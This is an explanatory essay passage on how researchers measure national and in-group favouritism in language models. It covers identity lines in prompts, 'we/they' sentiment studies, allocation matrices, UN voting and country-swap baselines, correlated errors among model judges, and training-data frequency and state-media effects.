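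The identity line also affected more practical judgements, though by less. In one case, a hospital was considering a medical chatbot, and the chatbot's sales representative praised the model it ran on. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it rated a chatbot that ran on GPT 0.15 points safer than one that ran on Gemini, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it rated the Gemini version 0.55 points safer. The line therefore moved the comparison by 0.7 points, the largest shift in twelve such comparisons. The smallest was 0.06, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

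### What the identity line measures

A model has the same training whichever identity the prompt gives it, so any fixed preference for its real maker raises *T* and *F* equally and cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. The difference measures the model's readiness to favour whichever identity it is given. Training must have produced that readiness, but it is not the same as a trained preference for OpenAI or Alibaba. Similarly, a boy could favour the Klee group without loving Klee's paintings.

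The result can't show whether DeepSeek favours China, but it still matters to users because the public versions of these chatbots generally have a line like this in their system prompts. Developers can also easily reduce the problem in a model that does not otherwise know its name by leaving the line out when the model has to compare its maker with a competitor.

The test could be extended by varying the country in the line, so that the same model is sometimes told its developer is Chinese and sometimes told its developer is French. The experiments on chief executives suggest this might have less effect than one would expect. Changing the model's identity moved preferences between companies by 41 to 88 points, but preferences between their chief executives by only 1 to 29. Gemini favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over his rivals in at least 95 percent of pairings, whichever identity it was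 given. Lehr and colleagues suggest that fame keeps these preferences stable. Models are trained on far more text about France than about any chief executive, so a single line may do little to change how they rate it, even though one completely determined how GPT-4o rated Ramp AI.

Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, assigned models identities that were closer to real cultures. They told models to be a person who valued individualism far more than collectivism when prompting in English, German and French, and the reverse when prompting in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The models then rated their agreement with statements such as "One should live one's life independently of others." On average, agreement with the opposing values fell about three times as much as agreement with the assigned values rose. The researchers call this out-group bias.

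That name seems too strong. The prompt specified which values the models should hold, so their lower agreement with the opposite values is partly instruction-following. Rejecting collectivism as a way to live is also different from treating collectivists badly. Finally, each language was paired with only one of the two identities, so the main design can't separate the effect of identity from that of language.

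### Does "we" mean the model's own group?

A model might also show favouritism without being assigned to a group. Lehr and colleagues tested this by replacing the names with pronouns and removing the system prompt. GPT-4o paired "we", "us" and "ourselves" with pleasant words, and "them", "others" and "themselves" with unpleasant ones, in 98 percent of cases, and Gemini did so in 81 percent. The researchers conclude that the models already associate the self with good things, and then extend that association to whatever name they are given.

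A simpler possibility is that people tend to write nicer things after "we" than after "they", and the models have learned this. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of these pronouns, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had 56 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and kept about a thousand of each per model after removing very short and repetitive ones. Many chat models would not simply continue the words, so the researchers gave them a random sentence from the web as context and told them to write a new sentence with the required opening. A separate program then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

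Sentences about "we" had 93 percent higher odds of being positive, and sentences about "they" had 115 percent higher odds of being negative. The corresponding increases in probability are smaller. For example, if 40 percent of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 56 percent of the "We are" sentences would be. All but four of the 56 models showed extra positivity towards "we", and all but six showed extra negativity towards "they". Both effects were generally weaker in post-trained models.

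For comparison, Hu and colleagues applied the same procedure to human-written sentences from four collections of web text of the kind used to train models. The increases were 68 and 69 percent, and most of the models did not differ detectably from this human average. The researchers also showed that the pattern changes with the training text. Training several models further on tweets by American partisans raised the increases from 86 and 82 percent to 361 and 550 percent. When the researchers first removed the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" from the tweets, the effects in GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, were no stronger than before the further training, and sometimes weaker.

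This is good evidence that models reproduce how people write about "us" and "them", but much weaker evidence that they favour a group of their own, because "we" in these sentences rarely seems to mean the model, its maker or its maker's country. In three of the published examples, "we" are a company apologising for an inconvenience, talented young people on their way up, and everyone now alive. After training on Republican tweets, GPT-2 produced a sentence in which "they" were "the evil Democrats who have failed America." A base model continues text as its likely author would, and people who write "We are" on the web are often introducing their own business or club, which one would expect them to describe positively.

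The pattern also doesn't depend on where the developer is based. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, repeated the test in Mandarin on ten Chinese models, generating 240,000 sentences from openings such as "We believe" and "They often". All ten models were more positive about "we" and more negative about "they". In DeepSeek-V3, the odds of a positive "we" sentence and of a negative "they" sentence were each about 40 percent higher. In real Chinese conversations, replies from ChatGPT, an American product, were also clearly more positive about "we". That would be hard to explain if "we" stood for the developer's nation.

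Written Chinese has one word for "they" when the group is all female and another when it is male or mixed. In the base models, the odds of negative sentiment were 10 to 30 percent higher for the female "they". Both words exclude the speaker equally, so sentiment depends partly on what else the pronoun suggests, not just on who it excludes.

Naming the group in the prompt would make clear who "we" are. Liu and colleagues did this for 240 social groups with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using openings such as "As old men, we believe". The gap between "we" and "they" was especially large for nationalities. For ethnic groups the gap was reversed, so a model can favour "us" in general but not for a particular kind of group. The researchers suspect that safety training caused this reversal. They state in their description of the method that they used the base version, which would make that explanation surprising,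 but elsewhere they describe the model as post-trained.

The result for nationalities comes from comparing "we" with "they" across a set of nationalities, so it shows that Qwen writes more warmly when speaking as members of a nationality than when describing one from outside. Even this result is not evidence of favouritism towards China. A test for that would have to compare "As Chinese people, we believe" with "As French people, we believe", and check whether models from other countries showed the same difference.

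Political identities have a similar effect to national ones. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) had five newer models complete the same two openings, with and without an American political persona. Both personas increased the overall bias. Conservative personas were more hostile to "them", and liberal personas were warmer about "us". GPT-4.1 scored the sentences from 0 to 100, and its scores differed from human ones by 12.6 points on average, so small differences between models mean little. It was also one of the five models tested, and it gave its own sentences the highest score for warmth towards "us". The personas make it clear who "we" are, but the prompt is again supplying the identity.

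### A matrix with two real countries

An allocation task avoids the question of what "we" means, because it needs no pronoun. Suppose a tester tells Qwen that two researchers with the same record are to receive grants, in thousands of dollars, and that one works in China and the other in France. The researchers have code numbers, and the prompt says nothing about where Qwen comes from. Qwen has to choose a column from a shortened version of Tajfel's 13-column matrix:

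| Column | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher in China gets | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Researcher in France gets | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

In a separate conversation, the tester exchanges the two countries, so that the researcher in France gets 7 to 19 and the one in China gets 1 to 25. The tester then reads the two answers together:

| First sheet | Countries exchanged | What the choices suggest | What they leave open |
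|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | Qwen wants the researcher in China to be ahead | Whether it favours China or disfavours France |
| E | A | Qwen wants the researcher in France to be ahead | Whether it favours France or disfavours China |
| C | C | Qwen wants equal grants | Whether it would favour one country in a less obvious comparison |
| E | E | Qwen wants large grants | Whether it wants them for both researchers or mainly for one |
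| A | A | Qwen tends to choose the first column or the smallest total | Whether it has any preference between the countries |

The most revealing pattern is A followed by E. On the first sheet, Qwen would be giving up 12,000 dollars for the researcher in China to keep the one in France behind. Need can't explain this. If Qwen were compensating for scarcer money in Chinese laboratories, it should choose E both times, since E always gives the researcher in China the most. The conduct of the French government wouldn't be much of a reason either, because a researcher is not responsible for it. Qwen might be trying to close an existing gap between the two, even if both receive less, but that is an unusual aim. The pattern would therefore be fairly strong evidence that Qwen favours one country more than the facts warrant.

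If Qwen favoured China over France, that would not be evidence that it did so because its developer is Chinese. If the French model Mistral made the same choices, a shared attitude to the two countries would be a better explanation. The tester could also add a line to the prompt identifying the model's developer as Chinese or French, chosen at random. If Qwen's choices changed with the line, they would depend on the identity in the prompt, as most of the preferences in the word-pairing experiments did. If they stayed the same, Qwen might have a lasting preference between the countries, or it might not have accepted the false identity.

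A model that cared only about the researcher in China would also choose E both times, so that choice does not establish fairness. A matrix like Lemyre and Smith's, in which one recipient's largest award comes with the smallest total, would distinguish this motive from fairness.

Even a complete set of matrices would measure only how a model treats individuals from each country, not how it describes the countries themselves. Qwen could give both researchers 13,000 dollars every time and still overstate how free the Chinese press is.

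## When does a difference in ratings reflect the facts?

To show that Qwen overstates how free the Chinese press is, a tester needs to know how free it really is. Some questions about countries have answers anyone can look up. Others require a forecast, which only later events can confirm, and some have no true answer because they depend on what people value. What counts as an unbiased answer is different for each kind of question.

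### What would an unbiased answer be?

When a question has a checkable answer, the unbiased answer is the correct one, even if it flatters a country. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, ask models whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010. A model that called it a tie to avoid offending anyone would be wrong. Mistakes suggest bias only if they favour the same side over many questions, and even then the model may just not know the figures. For that reason, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), which reuses questions from that paper, leaves out the factual ones.

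A tester can score forecasts only after the outcomes are known, and has to score many of them together. Suppose a model gives each of 100 Chinese companies a 60 percent chance of meeting its profit target, and 52 of them do. The model was too optimistic by 8 percentage points. If the companies' results are independent, the standard error is about 5 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Chance gaps of this size are even more likely if a recession can hit all the companies at once. The model may also be too optimistic about companies everywhere. Even large errors are not favouritism unless they favour one country's companies more than another's.

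A value judgement, such as which of two countries acted more justifiably, cannot be checked against a record. The best available test is whether the model applies the same standard to every country, so the tester has to state that standard, and others may reject it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a test that assumes people who differ only in age, gender or race should get the same answer. That assumption is sensible for loans, but the test also applies it to going on dates.

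Many tests don't make clear whether the model should describe the world or judge it. Wang and colleagues found this problem in more than half of the 37 fairness tests they reviewed. Chang and colleagues' test, in which models rate countries from very unfavourable to very favourable, has the same problem. There is no correct rating for a country, so the results can show that models differ but not that any of them is wrong.

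*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguishes bias as distance from reality from bias as distance from an ideal, usually equal treatment. If a model predicts that people from developing countries have had less schooling, and this matches the statistics, the model is unbiased by the first definition but biased by the second.

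According to Wang and colleagues, 32 of the 37 tests reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. Such a test would be a poor measure of ethnocentrism, because it would reward a model for giving every country 5 out of 10 for press freedom, even though that rating would be wrong for most of them. Wang and colleagues instead mix questions where the correct answer depends on the group with questions where it doesn't. Under American law, for example, a synagogue hiring an executive director is allowed to consider only Reform Jews, but most employers aren't allowed to consider religion at all.

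Whether a difference in ratings is favouritism depends on what the facts warrant. When a model describes countries, the right measure is therefore how far its descriptions are from reality. For individuals, such as the two researchers with the same record, the right measure is whether the model treats them equally, because national averages add little to what the record already shows.

### What a comparison of two models can show

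A model's rating of a country has several parts:

rating = model's general leniency + shared rating of the group + home effect + error

The shared rating is the part on which models from all countries agree. The home effect is the extra favour a model shows its developer's country. Suppose an American and a Chinese model rate how well each government obeys its own laws, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | United States | China | Gap |
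|---|---|---|---|
| American model | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Chinese model | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |

difference of differences = (8.0 − 6.0) − (7.5 − 6.5) = 1.0

When we subtract one of a model's ratings from the other, its leniency cancels because it raises both countries' ratings equally. When we then subtract one model's gap from the other's, the shared rating cancels too. Apart from error, the result is the sum of the two home effects. The American model could account for the full one-point difference, or the Chinese model could, or each could be adding half a point to its own country's rating.

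An external index can help show which model is wrong. If the index puts the United States ahead by 1.8 points on the same scale, the American model exaggerates the lead by 0.2 and the Chinese model understates it by 0.8. But the same ratings would lead to a different verdict if the true lead were different:

| True lead of the United States | American model's error | Chinese model's error |
|---|---|---|
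| 0 | 2.0 towards the US | 1.0 towards the US |
| 1.0 | 1.0 towards the US | none |
| 1.8 | 0.2 towards the US | 0.8 towards China |
| 2.0 | none | 1.0 towards China |
| 3.0 | 1.0 towards China | 2.0 towards China |

The difference of differences is 1.0 in every row, so it isn't enough to identify which models are wrong. In the first and last rows, both models err in the same direction, and one of them errs against its own country.

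A model can also have a home effect and still be accurate. Suppose we use a French model's rating, which puts the United States ahead by 1.4, as the shared rating. The American model then has a home effect of 0.6 and the Chinese model one of 0.4. If the true lead is 1.8, the shared rating is 0.4 too low, while the American model's lead of 2.0 is only 0.2 too high. Removing the American model's home effect would therefore make it less accurate.

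All this assumes that the parts add up, which they won't if one model uses more of the scale than another. Every gap between countries might be twice as large in the American model's ratings as in the Chinese model's. A tester should therefore include pairs of countries unconnected to either developer, such as Norway and Brazil. The result is also less certain than the individual ratings, because their errors combine. If each of the four ratings has an independent standard error of 0.2, the difference of differences has a standard error of 0.4, so a result of 1.0 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.8. Any difference in how much information the models have about a country would also affect the result.

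### What happens when people rate one another

Anthropologists and psychologists have used the same design with people. Almost all of the 30 East African groups in Brewer and Campbell's 1976 study rated themselves the most honest. They could not all be right, so most of them seem to have overrated themselves. We can infer this without an outside measure of honesty.

However, Brewer notes that people everywhere tend to treat their own group better than outsiders, so each group may be right that its members are the most honest and friendly *towards one another*. The groups may disagree only because the question doesn't say honest towards whom. Similarly, "Is the United States a reliable partner?" has one answer for Canada and another for Iran, so two models that assume readers from different countries could disagree without either being wrong. A tester can prevent this by adding "for Canada"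 or "for Iran" to the question.

Favouritism may also be one-sided. In *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) had African American and White American students judge both groups. Only the African American students favoured their own group. A difference of differences could be positive even in such a case. The group that gives more even ratings is also not necessarily the more accurate one.

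A group also does not treat all its rivals alike. Duckitt (2008), in *Ethnocultural Group Identification and Attitudes to Ethnic Outgroups*, surveyed 1,059 students from four South African groups. African students who thought more highly of their own group thought less of Afrikaners but more of Indians. Afrikaner students who thought more highly of their own group thought less of Africans but more of English-speaking Whites. A model may therefore show a home effect when it compares China with the United States but not when it compares China with Brazil.

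These studies don't show whether beliefs about groups are true. In *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013) asked 3,323 people in 26 countries to describe typical members of their own culture, then compared the descriptions with personality assessments of real people. Only 19 of the 105 correlations were statistically significant, and real differences explained perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the variation in what people believed. Yet the descriptions were fairly similar to those from different people in an earlier study, so people largely agreed about national character even though they were mostly wrong about it.

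Outsiders were no more accurate in research cited by McCrae and colleagues, in which people from six neighbouring countries generally agreed about the typical Russian, but their picture did not match Russians' measured personalities. According to *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, northern Italians, southern Italians and foreigners all believe that southerners are warm and northerners cold and organised, but ratings of actual individuals show no such difference. A French model could be just as wrong about the United States and China, even if it has no reason to favour either country.

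Other stereotypes are more accurate. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a post by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), cites more than 50 studies and describes the evidence for accuracy as overwhelming. It relies on reviews by the psychologist Lee Jussim, one of McCrae's co-authors. McCrae and colleagues accept that many stereotypes about age, gender and race are accurate, and report that their own list of traits captured age and sex differences well. National character seems to be an exception, so a tester cannot assume that a shared belief is either right or wrong.

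Critics dispute the baseline even in this research. They argue that people judge themselves against their compatriots, Japanese against other Japanese and Canadians against other Canadians. That would hide real differences between countries, so the stereotypes might be more accurate than they look. McCrae and colleagues reply that if everyone did this, every country would come out average, but countries' averages differ. This answers the extreme version of the objection, but a weaker version could still be right.

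### Why agreement among models is not truth

If models from several countries agree, it is tempting to treat their average as the truth. This would be reasonable if they made their mistakes independently, but they learn from much of the same text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges pick the better of two answers, using examples for which they already had trusted labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, and from this they calculated how many independent judges the ten were worth:

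effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

The ten judges were five models with two prompts each, including the Chinese model Qwen and the French model Mistral. Better models were no more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. These studies did not include questions about countries, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

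A model's confidence doesn't show that its ratings reflect the facts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer to a science question, they tended to repeat it each time they were asked.

Agreement between models can still be useful, because models that are wrong often give different answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the limit of this approach a shared-error floor, the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect such cases. Averaging models from many countries would reduce random error and dilute the home effects, but it would not remove shared mistakes. A tester needs a baseline from outside the models to find those.

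### Voting records as a baseline

Choi and colleagues took their baseline from 722 records of the United Nations Security Council. Its permanent members are the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China, and any of them can veto a resolution. In one test, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3 voted as each permanent member on 66 draft resolutions that the Council had not adopted. A model scored +1 when it voted for a draft the country had opposed, −1 when it voted against one the country had supported, and plus or minus a half when one voted and the other abstained. A positive total means the model made the country look more supportive than it was.

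| Country | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |

All four models overstated how supportive the Western members had been. Qwen's score for China is between Llama's and Mistral's, so there is no sign of a home effect here.

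Real votes are a good baseline, but this way of scoring them can mislead. A model that guessed at random would gain an average of half a point for each draft a country had opposed and lose half a point for each draft it had supported. Countries that often vote no will therefore seem to be favoured by any model that predicts badly. Random guessing does not fully explain the results, because Choi and colleagues also tested ten elected members, who rarely voted no, and 38 of the 40 scores were still positive. The models probably tend to predict yes in general, which is a kind of leniency.

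Other tests concerned matters of opinion, such as which of two permanent members is more uncooperative. There is no official record of that, so Choi and colleagues constructed a ranking from the votes on the same 66 drafts. A vote in favour scores 0.5, an abstention 0 and a vote against −1. To adjust for self-interest, they multiplied the scores for votes in favour by 1 − *s* and the scores for votes against by *s*, where *s* is the share of a topic's drafts that the country helped to write.

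This adjustment can make one country look far more cooperative than another that voted identically, just because it wrote fewer drafts. Suppose two countries each support ten drafts on a topic and oppose ten. If the first helped write 40 percent of the drafts, its score is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = −1. If the second wrote none, its opposition counts for almost nothing and it scores nearly 5. The ranking could also change if someone included the resolutions that passed, or gave votes for and against equal weight.

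On this baseline, China ranks first in six of seven topic areas, including human rights, and the United States ranks fourth or fifth in all seven. Every model placed China below its baseline rank, and the United States above its own, in at least six of the seven. Much of this apparent bias would occur even if the models ranked the five countries at random, because a country at the top can only move down. With random rankings, China would fall below its baseline rank in 5.2 areas on average, and the United States would rise above its own in 4.8. The models' results exceeded both averages.

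In another test, Choi and colleagues told the models that a resolution had failed because of a veto, when it had actually passed, and asked which country had cast the veto. Mistral named Russia about 89 percent of the time, while GPT-4o mini named the United States about 60 percent of the time. Choi and colleagues count every such answer as bias against the named country, since nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But the models had to name a country, and one that often vetoes is a sensible guess. Each country's actual veto rate would be a better baseline than zero, and it would fit their own definition of bias as distance from reality.

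Choi and colleagues conclude that models lean towards the Western members and against China and Russia. Qwen mostly leans the same way as the others, so the results are better evidence of a shared rating than of models favouring their home countries. How much of that shared rating is wrong depends on whether one accepts the paper's baseline.

### Swapping the countries

An identity swap avoids the need for an index. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 short accounts of possible crimes under international law and presented each one twice, swapping the two countries the second time. In one account, Russia's armed forces bomb an apartment building in the invented town of Eastville to kill a single militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the other version, Ukraine's forces drop the bomb and the victims are Russian. The model has to classify the act under the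 law, rate its severity, or argue for one side.

Abboud and colleagues tested seven models on 5,600 pairs of prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored how unevenly they treated the countries, from 0 to 15. Half of the 32 country pairs were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, made up of invented countries or real ones with no recent dispute, such as Spain and Portugal.

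| Model | Developer country | Countries in conflict or tension | Controls | Difference | Model rejects only one version as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | United States | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | France | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
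| Qwen3.5 397B | China | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | China | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

Every model was more uneven when the countries were in conflict or tension than in the controls. But the controls also scored well above zero, because two long answers always differ somewhat. To measure this, Abboud and colleagues changed only the opening sentence of some prompts and kept the countries the same. For the countries in conflict or tension, this change produced a score of 2.54, while swapping the countries produced 3.78, or 1.24 points more. For the controls, swapping added 0.57 points. So only 0.67 of the 1.24 points seem to come from the conflict or tension, though without the controls a tester might have attributed all 3.78 to political bias.

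Swapping the two countries keeps the rest of the text the same, but it can remove facts that matter. A model has learned something about the countries' real relationship, so one version may seem plausible and the other false. The two Qwen models often rejected only one version as false. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to accept the stated facts, the score for countries in conflict or tension fell by 1.08 points for Qwen3.5 122B and by 0.58 for Qwen3.5 397B. Moving the events from 2028 to 2023, a year covered by the models' training data, raised the larger model's score by 1.19.

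Some of what looks like favouritism is therefore a model correcting an apparent mistake. Abboud and colleagues point out that users still get unequal help. The remedy in these cases is to teach models to reason about hypothetical cases, but that may have no effect on a preference for one country.

The missing facts matter for some questions and not for others. The law of war binds both sides equally, so the history of a conflict should not decide whether bombing an apartment building is a war crime, but that history can decide whether an invasion is aggression or self-defence. Five of the 61 accounts concern aggression, and a model that treats the two countries differently in those five accounts may be applying the same law to different histories.

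The unevenness score also doesn't show which country a model favoured. Both Qwen models were especially uneven when China was involved, but this could mean that they favoured China, disfavoured it or refused to discuss it. Abboud and colleagues therefore had the judge name the favoured country separately. Across all seven models, it named Ukraine in 176 pairs and Russia in 28, and the United States in 154 pairs and China in 48. In a smaller sample, hiding the countries' names from the judge reduced the United States' share of the verdicts between it and China from 79 to 54 percent. Either the judge was itself biased, or it needed the names to detect real differences in treatment. Even the invented countries were not neutral. Aurelia came out ahead of Ferrum in 76 percent of the pairs with a clear favourite, perhaps because the names resemble the Latin words for gold and iron.

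A tester could put the relevant history into both versions, for example by stating which country attacked first. This would leave out fewer facts, but the false version would contradict the model's training data even more openly, so the model would be more likely to reject it. Invented countries avoid the contradiction, but a model has no existing bias for or against them that a test could measure.

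## Which effects of training data can look like favouritism?

Suppose a Chinese model rates China more generously than American models do, and an outside index confirms that its rating is too high. Its developer may have trained it to favour China, but the model could also have picked up the error from its training text. That can happen in at least four ways:

| What differs in the training text | How it could look like favouritism |
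|---|---|
| How often a group appears | A model picks Canada over Pakistan because it has seen the name far more often |
| The tone of the text around the name | A model is warm about Brazilians because most sentences about them were warm |
| How much the model can learn about the group | A model overrates a company because it never read about the company's losses |
| The language of that information | A model praises a government in Chinese but not in English because its Chinese sources were friendlier |

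The first two are frequency confounds, which are differences in ratings caused by how often, or in what contexts, a group appears in training text. The third is an information gap, which is a difference in the information models have about a group. These effects do not always shift ratings in the same direction, since a model trained on more text about a company has also been trained on more text about its scandals.

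### How often a group appears

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) studied ten early models, including GPT-2, in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*. GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. They called a country erased if its share of the world's English speakers was more than three times its share of the model's predictions. All ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda.

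To measure how badly a model erased countries overall, they added up one term for each erased country:

erasure = sum of (true share × log(true share / predicted share))

A country with 6 percent of English speakers and 1 percent of the predictions adds 0.06 × log 6, or about 0.11, to the score. GPT-NeoX, a larger open model, scored 0.46. When Schwöbel and colleagues replaced each country's share of English speakers with its share of country mentions in the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-NeoX, the score fell to 0.08. The model's predictions were therefore much closer to how often the training text mentions each country than to where English speakers live. Schwöbel and colleagues call this a correlation, and they did not change the training text to test whether the predictions would change. The result also does not measure favouritism, because predicting that somebody lives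 in Canada does not express a favourable view of Canada.

Frequency can nevertheless distort a measure of favour, as van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. Word embeddings, an older technique, represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A popular test for prejudice checks whether names typical of Black Americans are closer to unpleasant words than names typical of White Americans are. Van Loon and colleagues ran this test on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. The scores correlated at 0.23 with a standard measure of residents' implicit bias, and the association was still 0.22 after the researchers controlled for poverty, population, education and region.

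The association fell to 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero, when Van Loon and colleagues controlled only for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones. People use positive words more than negative ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency, so rare names end up near negative words. The test therefore found apparent prejudice wherever few Black people lived. Van Loon and colleagues say that name frequency explains all five of the associations they tested, which is slightly too strong. For residential segregation, the association was 0.12 with both the name-frequency control and the standard controls, but it was statistically significant only with the standard ones.

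Newer classifiers show a weaker version of this effect. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, replaced the people's names in 8,891 tweets with common names from different countries, then ran widely used tweet classifiers on the results. When the sentiment classifier's underlying model assigned a name a higher probability in a given tweet, the classifier tended to rate the tweet as more positive. The correlation was 0.18 for British names and 0.08 for Moroccan names. Overall it was 0.14, which explains only about 2 percent of the variation. Familiar names could also be a disadvantage, since British names increased the number of tweets that another classifier labelled as hate speech by 23.5 percent, while Moroccan names increased it by only 2 percent.

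The developer of OLMo, an open model, has published all of its training text, so researchers can count how often something is mentioned instead of guessing. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched 7.4 trillion tokens for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, then asked two OLMo models which of two items was more popular. The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of mentions. The choice of items inflated that figure, because half were among the most mentioned of their type and half among the least. The correlation was 0.70 among frequently mentioned places, the items most like countries.

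Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' popularity judgements follow training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia pageviews. But their published correlations show only how judgements and pageviews each relate to mentions, not how judgements relate to pageviews. The number of mentions is also a reasonable guide to popularity.

A habit of choosing familiar names is a bigger problem when familiarity is irrelevant. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports such a habit on multiple-choice questions in every model family tested. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 were much more accurate but still strongly biased towards popular answers.

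In a forced choice between two countries, a preference for familiar names would look like favouritism towards the better-known country. But it doesn't easily explain the preference for China that Bladon and Bent found in a Qwen2.5 model. That preference was far stronger when the alternative was the United States than when it was Indonesia or Venezuela, and a preference for familiar names should have produced the opposite pattern.

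### The tone of the text

Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, measured tone and frequency separately for BERT, an early Google model. They first trained a classifier to read positive or negative sentiment from BERT's internal activity, using sentences that mentioned no nationality. They then inserted nationalities into neutral sentences, such as "This Syrian person is neutral", and recorded how the score changed. Finally, they compared these changes with the average tone of the sentences in BERT's training text that named each group. Six of the 30 groups show how tone and frequency can differ:

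| Group | Sentences in training text | Average positivity of those sentences | BERT's sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1,554,000 | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| German | 593,000 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| Indian | 417,000 | 0.70 | +0.23 |
| Brazilian | 76,000 | 0.72 | +0.40 |
| Turk | 7,000 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Argentinian | 5,000 | 0.70 | +0.13 |

Across all 30 groups, the correlation between the tone of the text and BERT's sentiment was 0.59, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in sentiment unexplained. The correlation between sentiment and the logarithm of the number of sentences, calculated from the same published figures, is only about 0.06, so controlling for frequency alone would have removed almost none of BERT's nationality bias.

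In models trained on a single language, Köksal and colleagues found a pattern that looks even more like ethnocentrism. In one example sentence, a Turkish model gave Turks +0.16 and Greeks −0.17, while a Dutch model gave Turks −0.40 and Greeks +0.40. The Turkish model may have learned how people who write in Turkish describe the two groups. If so, the ethnocentrism came from those writers, and the developer contributed to it only by choosing Turkish text.

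A model's tone might also be more extreme than that of its sources. Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, had GPT-2 write 100 stories about the people of each of 193 countries and scored their sentiment from −1 to +1. Stories about South Sudan averaged −0.73, while news and magazine articles about or from the country averaged +0.17. For France the figures were much closer, at +0.38 and +0.50. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, not on these articles, so the comparison does not establish that its tone was more extreme than that of its training text. The stories were also more positive for richer countries and for countries with more internet users. Richer countries tend to have more internet users, and both factors are probably correlated with how often and how kindly people write about a country online, so we cannot tell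 from the stories which of these factors matters.

An experiment is better evidence because researchers control the training data. *State media control influences large language models* describes one in which researchers further trained Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers nearly 80 percent of the time. The effect carried over to other languages and was largest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese. Training text alone can therefore make a model favour a government, even when its developer is based in another country.

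Such text is already on the web, so developers do not have to seek it out. The same researchers found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection matched state-coordinated news, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the figure was as high as 24 percent. State media can make up an even larger share of the text available in smaller languages. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), they account for 17.8 percent of the web text in Uyghur.

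### The language of the question

A model trained on favourable Chinese-language sources about China and more critical English-language ones could give different answers depending on the language of the question. In a blind comparison for *State media control influences large language models*, nine people judged the answer in Chinese to a question about Chinese leaders or institutions more favourable than the answer in English 75.3 percent of the time. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes a newer test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries. The less free a country's media, the more often the model's answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than its answers in English.

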